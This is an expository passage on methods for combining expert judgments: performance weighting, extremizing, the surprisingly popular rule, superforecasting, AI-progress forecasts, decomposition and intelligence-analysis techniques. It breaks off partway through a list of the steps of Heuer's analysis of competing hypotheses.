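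Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, brought together 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions. About three quarters of the experts would fail the accuracy test at the 5 percent level. Averaging the experts' medians with equal weights produced errors 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted combination. Performance weighting therefore reduced error by about 39 percent, not the 65 percent they report.

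Most of that gain came from averaging the experts' whole probability distributions before taking the median, as the performance-weighted method does, rather than from the weights. With equal weights, this approach still made errors about 32 percent smaller than averaging the experts' medians did. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the medians of the equal-weighted and performance-weighted distributions were both close to 200. A few very high guesses can raise an average of medians a lot, but they only add some probability at the high end of a combined distribution.

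Performance weights reduced the error by about another 12 percent compared with equally weighted distributions, but the researchers measured this on the same questions they had used to set the weights. For a fairer test, they set the weights on 80 percent of each study's questions and scored the combination on the rest, averaging over the possible splits. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. But the score was again accuracy times informativeness, the same qualities used to set the weights. The performance-weighted combinations were slightly worse on statistical accuracy (.43 against .54) and scored higher overall because they gave narrower ranges.

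The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 questions, weights were set using each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight in at least one case, and seven of them received all the weight in some cases and none in others. Critics, including Robert Winkler and colleagues, have suggested that differences between experts on so few questions may be mostly luck.

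To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the experts in each panel 1,000 times. If the differences were due to luck, the real panel's average statistical accuracy should have exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in two or three studies, but it did so in 20. They estimated that luck could account for the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

They also treat this result as evidence against equal weighting, which goes too far. Even when experts differ in skill, ten questions can give a poor estimate of who is better, just as regression on a small sample can do worse than equal weights even if the true weights are unequal. Performance weights seem worth the effort when experts can answer many questions that closely resemble the real ones. Without such questions, an analyst can still ask experts for ranges and combine their full distributions with equal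 weights.

### Pushing an average away from one half

Extremizing is a way of correcting an average probability that is too close to one half. It multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant a, greater than 1:

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a × log(p / (1 − p))

This is the same as raising the odds to the power a. If the average is 70 percent, the odds are 7 to 3. When a is 2, the odds become 49 to 9, and the new probability is 84 percent.

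Whether 84 percent is better depends on whether the forecasters have independent evidence. Suppose an event has a base rate of 50 percent, and two forecasters each find a piece of evidence that is 7/3 times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Each correctly says 70 percent. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, someone who had both would multiply the odds by 7/3 twice and get 84 percent. But if both forecasters read the same newspaper story, the right answer is still 70 percent, and squaring the odds raises the expected Brier score from .210 to .231.

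The same holds for larger groups. Suppose n forecasters are all well calibrated, their forecasts have a variance of V across questions, and any two forecasters' forecasts correlate ρ. Calibration implies that each forecast's covariance with the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, is also V, and so is that of their average. But the variance of the average is only V(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The best straight line for predicting the outcome from the average therefore has a slope of

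n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A slope above 1 means the average should move further from the base rate. For ten forecasters, the slope is 2.7 if their forecasts correlate .3 and 1.2 if they correlate .8. If they all have the same information and use it equally well, the correlation is 1, the slope is 1, and extremizing can only do harm.

A combined forecast should be pushed away from the base rate, which may be far from one half. Suppose an event has a base rate of 10 percent and two forecasters with independent evidence each give it a 30 percent chance. Their combined evidence implies 62 percent. Squaring the odds would instead lower the forecast to 16 percent, because it lowers any probability below one half.

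Noise is a second reason to extremize an average, as Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. If the right answer is 95 percent, a forecaster can be too low by 25 points but too high by only 5, so random errors pull the average towards the middle. Taking the median avoids most of this problem, so the main reason left to extremize a median is that forecasters have different information.

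### The surprisingly popular answer

Extremizing strengthens whatever the group leans towards, so it cannot help when most people are wrong. *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule that sometimes finds the right answer even then. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

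One of their examples is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Many people say yes because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, and they expect others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect many others to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than the group predicted.

The model behind the rule assumes that people know how the vote would split if yes were correct and if no were correct, but not which answer is correct. Suppose 90 percent would vote yes if yes were correct and 60 percent if it were wrong, and each answer is equally likely beforehand. Someone who votes yes then predicts a yes vote of 78 percent, and someone who votes no predicts 66 percent. If the correct answer is no, the average prediction is about 73 percent but the actual yes vote is 60 percent, so "no" is surprisingly popular and the rule correctly selects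 it, even though the majority voted yes. If the correct answer is yes, the average prediction is about 77 percent and the actual yes vote is 90 percent, so the rule correctly selects yes, as the majority did.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made about 21 percent fewer errors than majority voting. Unlike performance weighting, it requires no past outcomes.

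But people have to be roughly right about how others vote. If the people in the example thought that about half of the group would say yes in either case, a yes vote of 60 percent would look surprisingly high, and the rule would choose the wrong answer. The rule also needs a large group. With 20 people, chance typically moves the share of yes votes by 11 points, almost as much as the 13-point gap the rule has to detect. Finally, some of the group must have information that points to the truth. Some people know the capital of Pennsylvania, but there may be no equally well-informed minority on next year's election.

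### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began the largest test of methods for improving forecasts, a four-year competition between university teams. The teams submitted daily probabilities for geopolitical questions, such as whether Serbia would become an official candidate for EU membership by the end of the year. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Don Moore, recruited thousands of volunteers and won. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner write that it beat the official control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second.

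The project randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions so it could measure what helped. Some received short training in probability, which taught them to begin with base rates and to average different estimates. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that the training improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent over the four years. Other volunteers worked in online teams, which Tetlock and Gardner report were 23 percent more accurate than individuals in the first year.

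Each year, the project also put the most accurate 2 percent of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into teams of about 12. Their success was not all luck. Tetlock and Gardner put the correlation between forecasters' results in successive years at about .65, and about 70 percent of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next.

In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues (2017) measured how much statistical adjustments improve combined forecasts. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to forecast 261 events either by trading in a prediction market, where the price serves as the group's forecast, or by stating probabilities directly. The market's prices were more accurate than the plain average of the stated probabilities. But when the researchers adjusted the same probabilities by giving less weight to old forecasts, giving more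 weight to people with good records and recalibrating the result, the teams' combined forecasts were more accurate than the market's prices.

In *Bias, Information, Noise: The BIN Model of Forecasting*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) asked why training, teams and selection worked. Their model treats each forecast as a signal about an underlying quantity that determines whether the event happens. Bias is a constant shift in the signal, information is the part of its variation that correlates with the outcome, and noise is the part that does not. More information and less noise both improve accuracy, but the data can distinguish them because information widens the gap between forecasts for events that happen and forecasts for events that don't, while noise spreads out the forecasts within each group.

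Noise reduction was a large part of the benefit of all three methods, accounting for roughly half of the improvement overall. Less bias and more information each contributed about a quarter. This is perhaps surprising for the training, which the project had designed mainly to reduce bias. Averaging would not remove all of the noise, because noise in this model includes errors that forecasters share on one question but not across questions.

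### Forecasts of AI progress

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament where 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* reviews the first 38 questions with known answers. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved. The last column squares the superforecasters' odds.

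| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters | Superforecasters, extremized |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 1.0% |
| MMLU (academic multiple-choice questions) | 25% | 7.2% | 0.6% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 6.0% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.06% |

Superforecasters gave these results an average probability of 9.7 percent, compared with 24.6 percent from experts. Four misses in the same direction are more serious than one, which would prove little, but they are not independent evidence because the same advances in AI probably caused all of them.

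Later forecasts had a similar problem. In a newer panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14 percent in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that a model had scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

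Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd, who was on the institute's panel and more bullish than most of its members, predicted a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI systems had reached 94 percent by September.

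The largest miss concerned mathematical research. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was around 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

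In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical participant's. Individual forecasters did worse than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, and the median was not clearly better than that algorithm. Taking the median did not remove the error that the forecasters shared.

### Why adjusting the aggregate would not have fixed it

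The table shows that extremizing would have made the AI forecasts worse, because they were on the wrong side of one half. Moving every forecast towards one half would have improved the AI forecasts but made others worse, since many of the tournament's questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

Weighting the two groups by past accuracy would have made little difference, because superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate across the resolved questions. An analyst could have favored the experts for their knowledge of the subject, but their average of 24.6 percent was still low, and they did worse on climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable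 electricity to be much cheaper than it turned out to be, and the experts were again further off. The experts may just have been more optimistic about technology, which happened to be right for AI.

Shifting every technology forecast towards faster progress would have repeated the experts' mistake on climate. Even within AI, forecasters erred in both directions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of publications. Most forecasters in Todd's review correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

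Correcting only the benchmark forecasts would have been more promising, since forecasters had underestimated several scores, but the size of the correction would have been hard to choose. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7. The same group was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Adding 20 points to both forecasts would have corrected the one for Cybench but made the one for FrontierMath about 19 points too high.

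The surprisingly popular rule might have helped if people who expected rapid progress had also known how sceptical everyone else was. But it relies on well-informed people being right, and most experts also underestimated how fast progress would be.

Todd's account of the errors suggests why arithmetic was not enough. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd often chose a forecast halfway between the two trends, and progress then followed the faster one. To pick the right correction in advance, an analyst would have had to know which trend would continue, which was what the forecasters were trying to predict. Todd also admits to misreading the scale. When a benchmark score is low, doubling it from 2 to 4 percent can take about as much progress as doubling it from 10 to 20. People who understand this can change their forecasts,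 but a formula that uses only the forecasts can't separate those who made the mistake from those who didn't.

### Language models as forecasters

AI systems have also become good forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench has compared them with superforecasters since 2024. Its questions come from data series such as share prices, and from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark adjusts scores for question difficulty and converts them to a scale on which 50 is an uninformed guess and 100 is perfect.

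In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5. By July 2026, several systems were level with them within the margin of error, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models, and then another model reviews the reasoning. It ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

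Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, mostly working alone and with little chance to update them. The institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions, and acknowledges that these estimates get less reliable with time. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the old baseline is still a weakness. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

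Good Judgment also points out that systems can see market prices and may copy them. In an earlier round, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated .994 with the prices it had received. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had scored worse than the price. After a correction for the number of tests, none had clearly beaten it, not even Cassi's system or the superforecasters' median, which came closest. A high rank on market questions may therefore depend heavily on the judgment of the people who set the prices.

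Tournaments on Metaculus avoid both problems, because professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the AI systems, which cannot see the professionals' forecasts. In spring 2026, the median of the ten best AI systems trailed a team of ten professionals by 1.25 points per question, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. A year earlier, the gap had been 20 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points in the following round. In that round, four of the ten professionals beat every individual system, down from nine in the spring.

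Combining AI forecasts also helped in these tournaments, but only up to a point. In the spring, the best system alone was 4.51 points behind the professionals, while teams of two to ten systems were about 2 points behind. Larger teams did worse, and in the summer a team of all 274 systems was 12.08 points behind. The additional systems were weaker, and many may make similar mistakes because their developers use the same few language models.

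Extremizing can change the result of such comparisons too. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a language model that beat a human crowd only after its developers rescaled its probabilities with a method that can stretch and shift the log-odds. Nobody adjusted the crowd's forecasts in the same way. A fair comparison would adjust both sets of forecasts, using constants taken from earlier questions.

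*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that by November 2026, specialised AI systems matched or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and general-purpose models were about six months behind them. Alexander is less certain how well these systems handle conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Those are harder to score because if the condition is never met, nobody learns what would have followed.

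## Splitting a question into parts judged separately

In decomposition, an analyst splits a problem into parts, people judge each part separately, and a calculation or a final judgment combines their answers. This differs from averaging, which combines several answers to the same question. For example, to estimate how many cups of coffee people in a city drink each day, someone could estimate the number of residents, the share who drink coffee and the number of cups each drinker has per day, and then multiply the three.

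People often know more about the parts of a question than about the whole. But the judgment of each part has its own error, and how an analyst splits the question can also change the answer.

### How errors in the parts add up

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) point out in *Judgmental Decomposition* that if two factors are each 20 percent too high, their product is 44 percent too high. Natural logarithms simplify the arithmetic because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. On this scale, an error of 0.4 means that an estimate is too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5, and an error of 1.0 means a factor of about 2.7.

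Suppose a direct guess has a typical error of 1.0, while each of three factors has a typical error of .4. If the three errors are independent, their variances add up to 3 × .16 = .48, so the product has a typical error of √.48, or .69. If each pair of errors has a correlation of .5, the covariances add another .48. The typical error is then .98, so splitting the question barely improves on the direct guess.

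A bias shared by all the factors adds up in full, so if someone puts every factor too low by .2, the product is too low by .6, or about 45 percent below the true value. This bias and the correlated random errors together give a typical error of 1.15, which is larger than the direct guess's error.

More generally, suppose there are k factors, each with a bias of b and a random error whose standard deviation is s, and any two random errors correlate r. Splitting beats a direct guess with a typical error of D if

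k s² (1 + (k − 1)r) + k² b² < D²

The formula resembles the one for averaging several judges, but averaging divides the sum of the errors by the number of judges, and multiplying factors does not. Splitting the question therefore helps only if the parts are much easier to judge than the whole. With three unbiased factors, the error in each must be less than 58 percent of the error in a direct guess if the errors are independent, and less than 41 percent if they correlate at .5.

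Errors in the parts partly cancel when they are negatively correlated. For example, someone who includes occasional coffee drinkers will estimate a higher share of drinkers but fewer cups per drinker, and the product may still be about right.

### When splitting helps with numbers

In 1975, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon gave 151 people either direct questions or versions split into parts (*The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*). One question was how many packs of Polaroid film Americans had used in 1970. People did better with the split versions, especially on subjects they knew little about.

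MacGregor and Armstrong later suspected that splitting helps mainly with very large, unfamiliar numbers, which people have trouble picturing. As an example, they cited a misprint in the 1975 article that turned 66.5 million cards sent to a radio station into 66.5 billion. Other papers repeated the figure, and nobody questioned it.

MacGregor and Armstrong first reanalysed the 1975 study and a similar one from 1988. They measured accuracy by the error ratio, which is the estimate divided by the true value or the reverse, whichever is larger, so that 1 is perfect. On six questions from the 1988 study with large answers and wide disagreement, the typical error ratio was 99.3 for direct guesses and 3.0 for split ones. On five questions with smaller answers and more agreement, such as the number of physicians, splitting raised the ratio from 1.8 to 2.3. But they chose the cutoffs for these groups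 when they already had the data, and five of the 16 questions fell into neither group.

In a new experiment, they then randomly assigned 280 people to direct or split questions. The table gives the average error ratios.

| Question | Direct guess | Split question |
|---|---|---|
| *Large numbers* | | |
| Car accidents per year | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 45.71 | 6.92 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 33.88 | 1.70 |
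| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| *Small numbers* | | |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.23 | 1.35 |

MacGregor and Armstrong report a roughly 20-fold improvement for large numbers, but they got this figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing them shows that the typical error ratio fell to about a quarter of its former size. Only the first three improvements in the table are statistically clear. Among the small numbers, splitting clearly hurt on one question (Argentine immigrants) and clearly helped on another (the coin), so the experiment is only weak evidence that splitting does harm when numbers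 are small.

Splitting the question about immigrants went wrong because the parts were no easier to estimate than the whole. People's estimates of each part varied as widely as their direct guesses at the answer. One part was the population of the United States, which the median participant got wrong by a factor of about two. Outside an experiment, an analyst would look that number up. One of the best reasons to split a question is that somebody may already have measured some of the parts.

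Splitting a question can improve estimates greatly when it removes an error that people share, as it did for the question about car accidents. There were 24.1 million accidents a year, but the middle half of the direct guesses ran from about 100,000 to 1.5 million. People agreed fairly well, but nearly all guessed far too low, so averaging any number of direct guesses would not have removed the error. The middle half of the split estimates ran from 1.2 million to 63 million. Splitting made people disagree more, but it removed most of their shared error.

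This is a problem for MacGregor and Armstrong's advice to try both versions of a question on a small group and keep the direct version if its estimates vary less. The test is attractive because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. It would have picked the more accurate version for five of the six large numbers, but on the question about car accidents it would have kept direct guesses that were typically off by a factor of 93.

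An analyst can also combine both kinds of estimate. In a 1991 study by MacGregor and Sarah Lichtenstein, people who had estimated a quantity by two methods tended to settle on a value between the two estimates.

Splitting questions made people in the 1994 experiment slightly less overconfident. Those who guessed directly expected 38.9 percent of their answers to be within 10 percent of the truth, but 10.9 percent were. Those who answered split questions expected 32.6 percent of their answers to be that close, but 9.0 percent were.

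### Splitting a probability

A probability can be split by asking about a related event. To estimate the chance that a tax bill will pass, a forecaster can judge the chance w that the governing party wins the next election, the chance x that the bill passes if it wins, and the chance y that the bill passes if it loses. The answer is

p = wx + (1 − w)y

Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer worked out in 1988, in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, how the random error in such an estimate depends on the component judgments, and compared it with the error in a direct one. The simplest case shows when there is a gain. Suppose the three judgments have independent errors, each with the same small variance as a direct judgment of p. The variance of the split estimate is then about

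w² + (1 − w)² + (x − y)²

times the variance of the direct one. This is less than 1 if

(x − y)² < 2w(1 − w)

If the election is even and the bill has a 60 percent chance after a win and a 30 percent chance after a loss, the variance falls to .59 of its former size. The calculation averages two judgments about the bill, which reduces noise in the same way as averaging two judges' estimates. If the party has a 90 percent chance of winning and the bill has a 90 percent chance after a win and a 10 percent chance after a loss, the variance rises to 1.46 times its former size. The judgment about the bill after a win gets nearly all the weight, so there is little averaging, and any error in the election forecast has a large effect.

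*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) tested this kind of splitting in two experiments. Graduate business students answered the same 32 general knowledge questions more than once so that the researchers could measure noise. Split probabilities were more consistent than direct ones and more accurate on a quadratic score (the Brier score is one example). The benefit came partly from less noise and partly from less extreme probabilities, which help people who are overconfident.

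In 1993, however, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin asked people for probability distributions over unknown quantities and found that splitting the questions brought little or no benefit in accuracy or calibration, even though they supplied the population of the United States. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, the study's participants said that the parts were easier to estimate than the whole. People's sense that splitting makes a question easier is therefore poor evidence that it improves their answers.

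### How the split can change the answer

Analysts often split a question by listing the ways something could happen. Engineers, for instance, estimate how likely a failure is by using a fault tree, a diagram of its possible causes. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to estimate what share of the cases in which a car won't start belonged to each branch of such a tree. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. People assigned the seventh branch an average of about 8 percent of the cases.

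Other participants saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. The first group had given these three causes 39 percent in total, so "all other problems" should have risen to about 47 percent, but it rose to only 14 percent. Experienced car mechanics also underestimated how much was missing. In another experiment, people thought a cause was more important when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one.

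Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found a related effect in 1994 when they asked students about the cause of death of a randomly chosen American. On average, the students gave natural causes a probability of 58 percent. But when students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three figures added up to 73 percent. The total for unnatural causes rose from 32 to 53 percent when the researchers split them into accidents, homicide and the rest. Tversky and Koehler proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and that a more detailed description brings more possibilities to mind.

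The true shares were about 92 percent for natural causes and 8 percent for unnatural ones. Splitting therefore moved the first estimate towards the truth and the second further from it. An analyst who doesn't know the true shares can't tell whether splitting helped or hurt. Rescaling the parts to add up to 100 percent removes the excess, but a category split into more parts can still get too large a share.

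These effects give whoever draws up the list a lot of influence. The tables of competing hypotheses that intelligence analysts use carry the same risk, since an explanation that nobody lists gets little attention. If a second analyst split the question without seeing the first split, comparing the results would at least show how much the answer depends on how the question is split.

### Experts score the parts and a rule combines them

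So far, the parts have been combined by arithmetic that is true by definition. A doctor who describes a tumour or an interviewer who rates a candidate's skills also judges parts, but there is no given formula for combining them. Somebody has to choose the weights or leave the combination to the expert.

Einhorn compared the two options in 1972, in the study of Hodgkin's disease mentioned earlier. Doctors could not yet treat the disease effectively. Three pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients, all of whom later died. They rated each slide on nine features they considered relevant, then rated overall severity. According to Dawes, the overall ratings barely correlated with survival time, and some correlations were in the wrong direction. A regression on the nine feature ratings did predict survival.

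A formula with nine weights can easily overfit, so testing it on new cases matters. Dawes and colleagues write that Einhorn developed the formulas and then validated them, and they use "validated" only for tests on data not used in the fitting. The relationship was modest but statistically significant, so the result seems to have held on new cases. The pathologists did worse than the formulas even though they could also see features of the slides that the nine ratings left out.

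The pathologists had noticed useful information and then lost it when they formed an overall opinion. Dawes thought this was typical of experts, and that they are much better at selecting and coding information than at integrating it. He noted that a chess grandmaster considers no more moves than a lesser expert but knows which ones to look at.

Einhorn still needed the survival times to find the weights. Kaufmann and Wittmann list a change of −.01 for a model of the pathologists' own overall ratings, so removing the pathologists' inconsistency did not help, and the problem was their weights. The pathologists may also have taken "severity" to mean something other than how soon the patient would die, which would make the comparison a little unfair to them.

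Scoring parts is less useful when each part is as hard to judge as the whole. In Pennsylvania, interviewers rated prisoners up for parole on four scales: how well they would do under supervision, their risk of committing any crime, their risk of committing a dangerous crime, and their potential for assault. Dawes and colleagues describe a one-year follow-up in which none of these ratings correlated above .06 with parole outcomes. A formula based on the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules had a correlation of .22.

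The interviewers' ratings were a little more informative about parolees who were convicted of new crimes. The rating for assault correlated .27 with the seriousness of the crime, but a record of past heroin use correlated .45. Unlike the pathologists, who had described what was on a slide, the interviewers had made four predictions instead of one.

### Hiring and admissions

The largest body of evidence on combining scored parts comes from employers and universities. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues collected 17 studies with 25 samples in which a formula and human experts used the same information about applicants, including test scores, interviews and work simulations. The outcomes they predicted were grades, training results, promotions and supervisors' ratings.

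The formulas predicted both work and academic outcomes better than the experts did. For job performance, the formulas' validity was more than 50 percent higher. The experts lost accuracy even when they knew the job and the organisation well.

Kuncel and colleagues took care not to favour the formulas. They excluded formulas whose developers had picked the cues by checking which ones predicted the outcome in the same sample. They never let a formula use information that the experts lacked, although the experts sometimes had more. When a study fitted and scored a regression on the same people, they lowered the regression's validity to estimate how well it would predict outcomes for new people. One comparison was looser because it took the formula's validity from one meta-analysis and the experts' from another, and the experts may not have seen the scores the formula used.

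The meta-analysis mixes formulas with fitted weights and formulas with equal weights, so it does not show how much of the gain an employer could get without performance data. In Yu and Kuncel's later study, a plain sum of the assessors' own seven ratings outperformed the assessors at the retailer and, narrowly, at the financial company. This suggests that an employer without performance data can often get a good part of the gain.

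In these comparisons, the experts and the formula started from the same parts, so any advantage of the formula must come from how it combined them. An employer who already collects separate scores gets this gain by adding them up, without splitting the job into finer pieces.

### Scoring first and deciding afterwards

Many organisations will not leave decisions to a formula. In 2019, Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed a compromise, the mediating assessments protocol, in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. The protocol adapts the structured job interview to decisions such as whether to buy another company.

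The decision makers first agree on a handful of attributes, such as the quality of the target company's managers and the savings from a merger. Different people then score each attribute from the evidence, without letting their view of one attribute affect their score for another. The board goes through the scores one at a time, and members hold back their opinions of the deal until they have seen every score. Then they discuss the deal as a whole and vote.

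Judging the parts separately should reduce the halo effect, in which a good impression on one point raises the ratings on others. This makes the errors in the parts less correlated. Otherwise, an investor impressed by a product demonstration might also rate the founders too highly, and the same mistake would count twice.

The idea goes back to 1956, when Kahneman was serving in the Israeli army. Interviewers gave each recruit an overall intuitive rating, which predicted performance poorly. Kahneman had them score six traits separately, including punctuality, sociability and sense of duty. The average of the six scores predicted performance better than the earlier ratings. An intuitive rating made after scoring the traits was also useful, and combining it with the average worked best.

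The army's result supports the order of the steps, but it also supports taking a plain average, which the protocol leaves out. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony advise against explicit weights because executives dislike them and because such weights leave no room for intuition about how the attributes interact. The meta-analysis by Kuncel and colleagues suggests that experts lose accuracy in this final, intuitive step.

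The objection to weights is stronger when one attribute can decide the matter alone. A low price can't make up for a technology that doesn't work, though in a weighted sum it might. The protocol therefore has people assess such attributes first. An organisation could do the same and still use a formula for the options that pass.

The direct evidence for the protocol is thin. The MIT Sloan Management Review article describes a venture capital firm that adopted the protocol's main features. Members of the firm said it saved time and led to distinctly better decisions on several investments, but the article says that "quantitative effects will take years to assess". Dozens of studies have found that structured interviews lead to more accurate hiring decisions than unstructured ones. But hiring provides many similar cases with fairly prompt results, whereas a board may buy only a few companies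 in a decade.

### Telling the two gains apart

The army compared overall ratings from an unstructured interview with averages of separate scores. Because it changed both the interview and the method of combining judgments, the comparison cannot show which change mattered more. To find out, an organisation could have interviewers score each part and then give an overall rating, while a clerk averages the part scores. Scoring the parts has helped if these later overall ratings are more accurate than those from an ordinary interview, and the averaging rule has helped too if the averages are more accurate than the later overall ratings.

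For numerical estimates, the gain comes from splitting the question. Multiplying residents by cups per resident gives the total, so splitting helps only if people judge the factors better than they judge the total. This is most likely when the total is far outside their experience and somebody can look up one of the factors. If they know the total fairly well, a direct guess is safer.

For ratings of people, tumours or investments, most of the well-tested gain comes from combining the parts by rule. Splitting is still necessary to produce the judgments that the rule combines, and it works best when experts can observe each part directly. Raters who fill in a scoring rubric, including one for an AI system's outputs, lose much of this gain if they then choose the overall score by intuition.

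## Structured techniques in intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysts often have to judge which of several explanations fits a set of reports, some of them vague, wrong or deliberately misleading. Many agencies teach structured analytic techniques for this task, in which analysts write down hypotheses, evidence and assumptions and assess them piece by piece. Richards Heuer of the CIA and others developed the techniques as optional aids, but they became a standard part of training after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion.

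### The Iraq estimate

In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq. Such an estimate is supposed to be their most authoritative joint assessment. According to *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a later presidential commission's report, the estimate said that Iraq had biological weapons, had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and could build a nuclear device by the end of the decade. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

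In July 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that the main judgments either went beyond the underlying reports or were not supported by them (Kerr, 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). The committee blamed a "collective presumption" that Iraq had an active and growing weapons programme, which led analysts to treat ambiguous evidence as conclusive (CNN, 2004). The commission called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about these weapons (Salon, 2005). It also criticised them for not making clear how much of their analysis rested on assumptions. An informant code-named Curveball had made up some of the important evidence.

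Many people in several agencies had worked on the estimate, but they shared the same mistaken presumption, and more reviewers of the same kind would not have corrected it. A procedure that made analysts take the opposite hypothesis seriously might have helped more. An essay published by Air University argues that considering several hypotheses would probably have made the estimate more accurate and informative, but that, given Iraq's past behaviour, analysts would probably still not have concluded that it had no such weapons.

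In 2004, Congress passed an intelligence reform act that required agencies to use structured techniques. According to *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), Britain and other Western countries made similar reforms, and agencies adopted most of the techniques with little testing because they seemed sensible.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses, step by step

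The best-known technique is Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH. Heuer designed it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour evidence for what one already believes. It has eight steps:

1. List the hypotheses. They should exclude one another and, if possible, cover every possibility.
2. List the relevant evidence, including anything that is missing but should have turned up.
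3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Go along each row and rate how consistent the evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that fits all the hypotheses equally well.
5. Add up only the negative ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the total closest to zero is the most likely.
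6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few important pieces of evidence were wrong.
7. Report how likely each hypothesis is.
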